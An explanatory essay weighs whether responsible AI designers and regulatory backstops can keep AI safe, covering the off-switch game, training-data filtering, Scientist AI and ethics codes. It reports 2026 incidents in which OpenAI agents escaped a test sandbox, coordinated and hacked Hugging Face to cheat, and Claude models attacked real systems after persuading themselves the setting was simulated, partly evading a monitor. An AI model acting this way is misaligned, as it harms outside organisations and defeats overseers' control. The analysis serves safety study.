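# Scientist Responsibility and Regulatory Backstops as Conditions for Safe AI

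## What does the argument claim?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or people losing control of a system they built. Experts disagree about what this requires. One common answer is that the people who build AI systems must make responsible choices, with laws as a backstop when they do not. Some heads of large AI companies hold a version of this view, as do some of the scientists who criticise those companies most sharply. Some opponents think binding rules would do more damage than the dangers they address, while others think no amount of care and ordinary regulation can make the most powerful systems safe.

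### Models, agents and rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Alberto Romero judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead the field in 2026. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta also train large models.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 how developers make a large language model. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* uses the ChatGPT of that time as its example. OpenAI trained a network of 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word in several hundred billion words of text. It then trained the network further on conversations that paid workers had written, and after that on people's rankings of its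 answers. What each stage rewards is a design choice, as are the training data, the tools a system can use, its safeguards and how it is released. Scientist responsibility is the duty of researchers and engineers to foresee harm from what they build and to choose designs that reduce it.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to carry out a task with many steps without waiting for a person at each one. It can send an email or spend money itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it.

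Society has several ways of holding a developer to a good choice, and they differ mostly in what happens after a breach. Suppose the choice is to test each new model for whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Some ways are forms of self-regulation. A company may make a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise to run the test, and if it breaks the promise it usually loses only some reputation. An association of engineers may write the test into a professional code, which applies to individuals rather than their employer and has force only as far as the association can discipline its members. Statutes and liability, by contrast, are binding rules. A legislature may pass a statute that requires the test of every company it covers, and a regulator can then fine a company that skipped it, even if nobody was harmed. Liability, the duty to pay for damage, usually applies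 after the harm, when an injured person sues and persuades a court. Russell's testimony mentions an early case in which an American radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Designers' choices largely determine whether an AI system is safe.
2. Education, professional norms and incentives can bring designers to choose well.
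3. The law can catch the cases in which they do not.
4. So people can keep AI safe.

"Safe" here means that the chance of serious harm is acceptably low, not zero, as with aircraft or power stations. People disagree about how low it must be. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Russell pointed to European nuclear plants, which must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year.

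An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Suppose designers choose badly in one system out of five, and the law stops nine in ten of those before they do damage. Out of a hundred systems, two then reach the public badly built and eighty reach it well built. If a badly built system has a one-in-ten chance of causing serious harm and a well-built one has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the average chance per system is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001, or 0.0028. But if careful building achieves less than its practitioners believe, and a well-built system still has a one-in-twenty chance of causing serious harm, the average is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.042. That is fifteen times as high, though designers are no more careless and the law works just as well. A law aimed at careless designers does not prevent the failures of careful ones. Those failures depend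 on premise 1, which is a claim about technology, while premises 2 and 3 are claims about people and institutions.

### Sufficient, necessary or merely helpful

The claim that safe AI depends on responsible scientists and good law could mean three things. It could mean that the two conditions are sufficient, so AI is safe wherever both hold. It could mean that they are necessary, so AI is not safe unless both hold. Or it could mean that each condition makes AI more likely to be safe.

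A hospital might use an AI agent to buy supplies. The developer tests it carefully and bars it from placing any order above $10,000 without a manager's approval, and an inspector confirms that it complies with the law. In its third month, the agent splits a $90,000 order into ten small ones, which neither the developer nor the inspector had thought to test for, and the hospital runs short of money for a drug its patients need. Both conditions held, but they were not sufficient to prevent harm. A second hospital might use the same kind of agent in a country with no AI law, supplied by a careless developer who sets no spending limit. Its accounts office still checks every order by hand, as it always has, and stops the bad ones. The patients are safe even though neither condition is met, so the conditions are not necessary. They may still help. The spending limit presumably stopped other bad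 orders at the first hospital, and a limit would make the second safer too.

In premise 1, "choosing well" has to mean doing what a competent and careful designer would do with the knowledge available at the time, and such a designer can still fail. A defender of the sufficient reading will object that a truly responsible developer would have tested for split orders. But if "choosing well" means choosing whatever turns out to be safe, premise 1 is true by definition and is no longer a claim about the world.

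Much of the disagreement over the argument comes from switching between these readings. Line 4 follows only if the conditions are sufficient. If they are only necessary, nobody should give up either one, but having both may not be enough. If they merely help, a government still has to ask what each costs and whether something else would help more.

### A backstop or a legal minimum

A regulatory backstop, in the strict sense, is a set of binding rules, with an enforcer, that takes effect when voluntary restraint fails. Examples include liability and a regulator's power to order a faulty product off the market. A legal minimum, such as a licence or a test that every model must pass before release, differs because it applies to everyone from the start, including careful developers.

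A backstop places little burden on careful developers, but it works only if someone notices the failure in time and a court order or payment can remedy the harm. Those conditions usually hold for a defective toaster, but not for an epidemic that someone started by following a model's instructions. People who worry about catastrophe therefore tend to ask for a minimum standard, while companies that think such fears are overblown tend to prefer a backstop.

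The two can also be hard to tell apart. Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, describes three lines of defence: first market forces and ethics, then existing law, then new AI law. A risk reaches each later line only if the one before fails to stop it. Tao treats ethics as voluntary goodwill, which works when safety serves both developers and their customers and works less well when their interests diverge. Cybersecurity serves both, since few people will buy a system that is easy to break into. The scheme resembles a backstop, but it applies to types of risk. Once legislators decide that ethics and existing law cannot handle a type, the new statute binds every developer, including those who never misbehaved.

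Russell asked the Senate for a minimum requirement and a backstop. The minimum was that providers must show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it, which is the principle behind the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and (his example) sandwiches. He accepted that some providers might be unable to do so ("so be it"). The backstop was immediate withdrawal from the market, possibly with fines, for any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers.

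### From the bomb to Asilomar

The part of the argument about scientists is much older than the part about AI law, and it began with nuclear weapons. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a statement signed by eleven people, most of them physicists, including Albert Einstein. Russell and Einstein (1955), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They called on scientists to meet and appraise the danger, and on governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They doubted that a ban on the weapons alone would work, because once war broke out each side would start building bombs again for fear that the other would. They gave scientists the task of warning but did not ask any of them to stop work. The manifesto led directly to a 1957 conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and so to the Pugwash movement, as Pugwash's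 *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* recounts.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had signed the manifesto, went further when he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash forty years later. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) endorsed a call by Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the American bomb project, for scientists everywhere to refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. He also proposed guidelines for scientists' conduct, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath" like the one doctors take.

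In *The social conscience of scientists*, Rotblat (1999) favoured a pledge for new graduates that an American student group had introduced. Graduates promise never to put their scientific training to a use "intended to harm human beings" or to damage the environment, and to consider the ethical implications of their work before acting. The word "intended" suits a weapons laboratory better than an AI company, where the usual fear is unintended harm, so the second promise matters more for AI. Rotblat also borrowed the mathematician Michael Atiyah's reasons why scientists in particular have this duty. People who create something should care about its consequences, and scientists understand the technical problems better than the average politician or citizen, so they can warn of dangers early.

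Rotblat thought it "far better that any control should be exercised by the scientists themselves" than through domestic law, because he feared that an alarmed public would impose rules harmful to science. To accompany the oath, he wanted ethics committees under the national academies to review research proposals. But for nuclear weapons, where the danger was greatest, he wanted a binding treaty to prohibit possession.

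In January 2017, AI researchers drew up a list of their own duties at the Asilomar conference ground in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 points, and about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed it. Principle 9 makes designers and builders "stakeholders in the moral implications" of how people use and misuse their systems, with a responsibility and an opportunity to shape those implications. Under principle 5, teams should cooperate so that none cuts corners on safety. Principle 22 calls for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves, but doesn't specify who should impose it. The document treats law mainly as a subject for research into how legal systems might keep pace with AI. On the readings above, principle 9 commits its signers only to the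 claim that responsible design helps.

### Who holds the argument now

In his 2023 Senate testimony, Stuart Russell called for both regulation and a culture of safety. Four days before the hearing, major AI companies had announced voluntary commitments, but Russell observed that on several kinds of unacceptable behaviour they had promised only to "give significant attention" to the matter. He hoped that researchers would eventually build AI with mathematical proofs of its safety, which the law could then require. Until then, he told the senators, "only regulation and a pervasive culture of safety can prevent serious harm." He was claiming that both are necessary, and he said explicitly that a system could meet his basic safety requirements and still do harm. He thought neither condition would stop a malicious group from deliberately running an unsafe system, so he also suggested computer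 chips that will not run software without proof that it is safe.

He has since become blunter about timing. In a September 2026 interview in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he called for "a barrier across the track", a minimum legal requirement that developers demonstrate a system has the necessary safety properties before they proceed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose company has interests at stake, has gradually come to a similar view. In June 2025 he opposed a proposal in Congress to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported his warning that it would leave "no national policy as a backstop". At the time he wanted only a federal requirement that developers publish how they test their models and reduce the risks.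 Leading companies already did this voluntarily, but he thought their incentives might change as models grew more powerful. A year later he wrote of transparency laws and similar measures: "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he was now asking for mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

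By September, Amodei also doubted that careful building by developers was enough. Anthropic had aimed to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed, so that rivals would compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that careful building also needed time, and that developers had to slow the growth of their models' abilities until safety work caught up. Part of his reason was an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to agree on standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replying: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

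Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), is the fullest current statement of the argument. He writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and on the societies that govern it. Whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and a regulatory backstop would require it of those who are unwilling. He adds that "with the right choices" we can make the risks "very small". This comes close to claiming that responsible scientists and a backstop are sufficient for safe AI, provided that the right choices include those of governments. The law he asks for goes further than a backstop. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five principles, including compulsory risk assessments, independent testers with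 the power to block a model, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model may develop its own successor without human involvement.

Tao makes the boldest claim of the three. He expects six control mechanisms to reduce the risks to "residual human errors". Developers would build three of the mechanisms into AI systems, and society would establish the other three around those systems. The scheme is a design for legislation, and no country has tried all of it.

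### Who rejects it

Some commentators distrust binding rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic and other established companies from new competitors, who could not afford to comply. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) accepts that AI poses real risks but objects to governments dictating how fast innovators may work. It adds that the harms OpenAI feared from its GPT-2 model in 2019 did not occur. Romero reports that President Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

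Others find the argument too weak for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *Superintelligent AI*, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence outright. The Future of Life Institute, which coordinated the Asilomar principles, published a statement in September 2025 calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the best practice that Anthropic holds up as an example to its rivals "woefully inadequate" for what the companies are racing to build.

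## How much of an AI system's safety can its designers decide?

Premise 1, that designers' choices largely determine whether an AI system is safe, is a claim about engineering, so we can test it by asking what each choice can achieve. Researchers have worked out detailed proposals for the objective, the training data and the choice between a system that acts and one that only answers questions. Serious problems with permissions and testing emerged in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

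### The objective

A system that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody programs a survival instinct into it, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Stuart Russell and a fourth researcher looked for an objective that would remove this reason.

The game has two players, a human and a robot that is considering some action. The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is worth most to the human, but it is uncertain what that is. The human cannot write down all her preferences, though she can usually tell a good proposal from a bad one.

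Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and she reliably allows the good action and blocks the bad one, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. The robot therefore does best if it leaves the switch alone so that she can use it. Waiting yields 4 more than acting at once because her decision carries information, since she presses the switch only when the action would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or hurt her.

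People make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 - 10e. At an error rate of one in ten, waiting yields 5, compared with 2 for acting at once. The two are equal at e = 0.4, and above that rate the robot does better by ignoring her.

The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.9, acting yields 8 and waiting yields 9 - 10e, so it stops deferring once she errs more than one time in ten. In this example, the robot defers exactly when it expects her to be wrong less often than its own best guess. If it is certain that the action is good, any chance of human error makes it bypass her. This is sometimes the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

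*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to other kinds of imperfect human and similarly concludes that, when people err, a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want. But designers cannot add as much uncertainty as they like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful. A hospital's purchasing agent with too much uncertainty, for example, would ask a manager about every box of gloves. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff.

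The game shows that deference can follow from a system's objective, which is encouraging for premise 1. But it assumes that the robot aims at the human's good, that there is only one decision, and that her response is the only way to learn what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch and learn more before deciding. Developers of large language models don't write such an objective into their systems. They reward behaviour during training and hope the resulting system pursues what they intended. The threshold also creates a problem for future systems, because a machine that judges better than its supervisors, or mistakenly estimates that it does, has less reason to wait for them.

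### The training data

A model that never learns how to do something dangerous doesn't need to be trained to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on knowledge relevant to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained a series of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For another, a strong filter removed documents that matched a blocklist of terms, which cut 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the shorter final stage. Weaker filters used several steps, including classification by a small language model. Other variants applied the filter in only one stage, or combined it with safeguards added after training.

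The experiment targeted open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to download and train further. That further training can undo training that only taught a model to refuse. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times better than previous results from safeguards added after the initial training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The most resistant model combined the strong filter with two safeguards added later.

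Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information it was given, for instance through a search tool. Designers who filter a model's data can therefore undo that protection through what they allow it to access. The models were also small, and the experiment cannot rule out that a much larger one might work out some of the filtered information from ordinary biology. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because breaking into computers draws on much the same knowledge as writing and repairing software. A filter strict enough to remove hacking knowledge would presumably also make a model worse at programming.

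### Acting or only answering

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, thinks the leading companies were wrong to set out to build agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argued that capable agents may deceive people or try to preserve themselves, and that nobody should build them on the present path while a safer alternative is available. Their alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that models the world and answers questions about it without goals of its own. It could help human researchers and serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before it takes them.

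Bengio does not think a chatbot is free of goals just because it mostly answers questions. It has learned to imitate human writing, and so perhaps human drives. Further training then rewards it for answers that please the people rating them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design meant to avoid both problems. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

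Before training, software would separate facts in the data from records of what people said. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of computations would count as facts. The software would label nearly everything else as something a particular person wrote at a particular time, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. An ordinary language model would learn to continue a sentence in which someone begs not to die, whereas the Predictor would have to explain it as evidence about the writer.

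Training also ignores whatever happens after the Predictor gives an answer, a requirement that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, illustrates the reason with a footballer. A Brazilian player who wants to predict a World Cup match correctly can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A system that earned rewards when its forecasts came true would have the same incentive to steer events. The Predictor's training compares its answers only with a fixed set of past data, so steering events brings it no reward. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

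In LawZero's example of the guardrail, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely the answer is to lead to a harm on its designers' list, compared with giving no answer. The result is 30%, far too high for a deadly toxin, so the system returns no prediction.

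A theorem in the 2026 paper also bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor that would do serious harm even behind the guardrail. This chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of such Predictors among those that fit the training target equally well, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is one thousand, the chance is at most one in a million.

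The safety argument depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a disaster would require the Predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way, which random errors very rarely do. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Nobody has measured either quantity in a working system. A sceptic could object that a goal-seeking process might still form inside the network. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a process would have to show up in the system's explanations or produce the same rare pattern of errors, but they concede that a network may contain beliefs it cannot put into words.

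Most of the progress since 2025 has been theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting of data must achieve, but they have no finished algorithm for it. LawZero describes Scientist AI as still being built, as did Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* in November 2026. Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Canada and Germany have given LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, which will pay for researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero will need a lot of both, because a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to Bengio in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

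Even a finished Predictor would settle only part of the question, because the theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent that somebody builds around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it. Some customers will also want a system that can act, such as a hospital that wants its supplies ordered. Once a developer connects the Predictor to software that acts on its answers, somebody has to decide what that software may do.

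### Permissions, testing and release

Permissions, such as the hospital agent's $10,000 spending limit, are the most familiar kind of safeguard. In *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues that the real source of risk is the freedom to act that people give a language model, not the model itself. He has a point, since a model can't damage systems it has no way to reach. But permissions are useful only if the system obeys them or can't get around them, and tighter limits usually reduce the amount of useful work it can do.

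To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to switch off the safeguards that stop it from hacking. The model is then at its most dangerous, often before anybody knows what it can do. Developers therefore run such tests in a sandbox, a set of virtual computers that they have tried to isolate from everything else, and the safety of the test depends heavily on whether that isolation holds.

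At release, a developer can publish a model's weights, sell access through its own servers or restrict access to a few customers. Anthropic at first limited the release of its Mythos model in 2026 (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add standing instructions, filters and monitors, which can make a very large difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in one hacking test, a model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is some of the best evidence for premise 1, because the model stayed the same. OpenAI ran the comparison only after an incident in which those protections were missing.

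### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. The attacks were supposed to stay inside a sandbox without internet access, and each agent was supposed to work alone. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software, and then a way to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

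Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it.

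Several of the failures were human choices. OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards that limit hacking, as such a test requires. It also ran these tests without its chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, though no test required this. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors over the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. The tasks were also badly chosen. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff restarted the tests on 7 July, after an outage that the agents had caused, although warning signs went back weeks.

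Other failures lay in the models' conduct. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate or to attack an outside company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the others. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part. The attack did not raise the agents' scores, because it was meant to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

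The model's training also helps explain the conduct. OpenAI reviewed that training for its technical report and found that agents had earned rewards for tampering with systems they were not supposed to touch. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to teach it, but people had chosen the rewards that produced it, and there were too many exercises for them to make sure each one worked as intended.

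Premise 1 is ambiguous about whether designers can foresee an AI system's conduct or only influence it. OpenAI's choices largely determined what the agents did, in the sense that different choices would very likely have led to different conduct, but its designers did not know what conduct their choices would lead to. The argument for safe AI needs designers who can foresee the results of their choices, which is much harder than influencing those results.

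### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises that an outside partner had built, where the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, so these models did not have to break out of anything.

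Neither company had properly checked the connection, and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct matched what people wanted.

But the models did not all behave alike. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and kept going. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that everything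 around it was simulated.

To test whether that belief explained the behaviour, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it was given. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic revised its view, attributing the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also regretted having relied on the models' own statements about what they believed.

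The same reasoning could also mislead a safeguard. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 record, the program flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's reasoning included and about half with it removed. A correct connection would not have prevented the conduct either. In a separate test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions there as well.

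Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle and earned a reward only for accepting that it could not finish. There was weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it for release. Later experiments suggested that the exercises reduced biased reasoning. On a ten-point scale, where lower is better, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake.

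A more cautious company might have kept the exercises, so the decision partly supports premise 1. But Anthropic's own tests gave it little reason to think that much was at stake, and a competent and careful designer might have made the same decision. Better training has since helped. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still a worrying rate for models whose developer knew what to look for.

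### What designers do not control

Testing will always miss some behaviour. Anthropic had never given its models an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, though it has now added one. More testing helps, but a model can meet far more situations than anyone can test, and some models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

Developers lose most of their control over a model once they publish its weights. Anyone who downloads a copy can retrain it or run it without the surrounding instructions and software that made such a difference in OpenAI's test. Filtering the training data is harder to reverse because the model never learned the missing knowledge, though a determined user can teach it some of it.

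People can also misuse a well-built system. An accurate forecast of which chemical steps will work is as useful to a poisoner as to a toxicologist. Designers can add safeguards that refuse certain requests and watch for suspicious patterns, as LawZero's guardrail is meant to do, but these safeguards have to infer a user's purpose from what the user chooses to reveal.

Finally, a developer's safety decisions cover only its own systems. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source models, to become as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and warns that some people will use them for deliberate attacks. Even if Bengio's guardrail works, it will restrain only the agents whose developers install it.

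## Do codes of ethics change what researchers do?

Premise 2 is that education, professional norms and incentives can lead designers to choose well. Professions usually start with a code of ethics. The best known in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that adopted its first code in 1972 and revised it in 2018. The ACM offers the code as a basis for ethical decisions, and an experiment can test whether it serves that purpose.

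### The ACM experiment

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave a questionnaire to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to more. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 short cases, most adapted from dilemmas programmers had posted online, and for each case chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

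The code made no statistically significant difference in any case, for students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars kept their pollution within legal limits only when they detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had the code, 21 (43%) said they would write such test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 (38%) who did not have it.

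This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The groups were so small that the margin of error on the difference between those percentages is about 19 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a ten-point reduction in willingness to cheat. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the text of the code adds to a general appeal. In some cases, the code had little room to improve students' answers. When asked whether they would take work data home on a personal drive, more than nine in ten students in both groups chose to stay late at the office instead.

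The answers were also hypothetical, and people probably describe themselves as more principled than they are under a deadline. A code that can't change hypothetical answers seems unlikely to change a decision that would lose someone a bonus. But a questionnaire that people fill in alone leaves out some of the ways a code might work in an office, where an engineer can point to it when she refuses a request.

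McNamara and colleagues adapted their design from a 1998 experiment with business students, which also found no significant effect. Several other studies outside computing did find fewer unethical decisions when a code was present. Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than having the code. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see how their own decisions resemble notorious cases. But students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so knowing the story may not explain their answers.

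Ethics courses face a similar difficulty. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on how computer science students choose jobs, describes an earlier study of students on a computing ethics course. When they made decisions, few referred to the ethical theories they had been learning. The paper also cites research finding that working engineers tended to see a product's ethical consequences as many steps removed from their own part in building it.

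In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers each build a program to predict people's performance in mathematics, and randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data and knowledge of AI ethics. Biased data caused most of the bias in the programs' 8.2 million predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. In a large company, whoever decides which data to buy or collect may therefore influence the result more than the engineer who uses it, however conscientious that engineer is.

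### Enforcement and reminders

Research on other occupations suggests that a code's effect depends on the organisation's culture and on enforcement. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt concludes that the mere existence of a code has no discernible effect, and that a code makes a difference only when it is part of an organisation's culture and actively enforced. He relies on two other works and *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño of more than 30 years of studies on unethical decisions at work. Natalie Schell-Busey's dissertation, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), found that codes do improve decisions and behaviour. It also found that enforcement and support from top managers improve them, so its findings conflict with the meta-analysis less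 than they seem to.

The closest thing to a test of Rotblat's proposed oath for scientists comes from Dutch banking. Since 2015, Dutch law has required every bank employee to swear to act with care and put the customer's interests at the centre, and those who break the oath can face disciplinary proceedings. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent professional auditors posing as customers to 201 bank branches. Each auditor said they wanted to buy an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings. The honest advice was to use the savings, but the bank would earn money from a loan.

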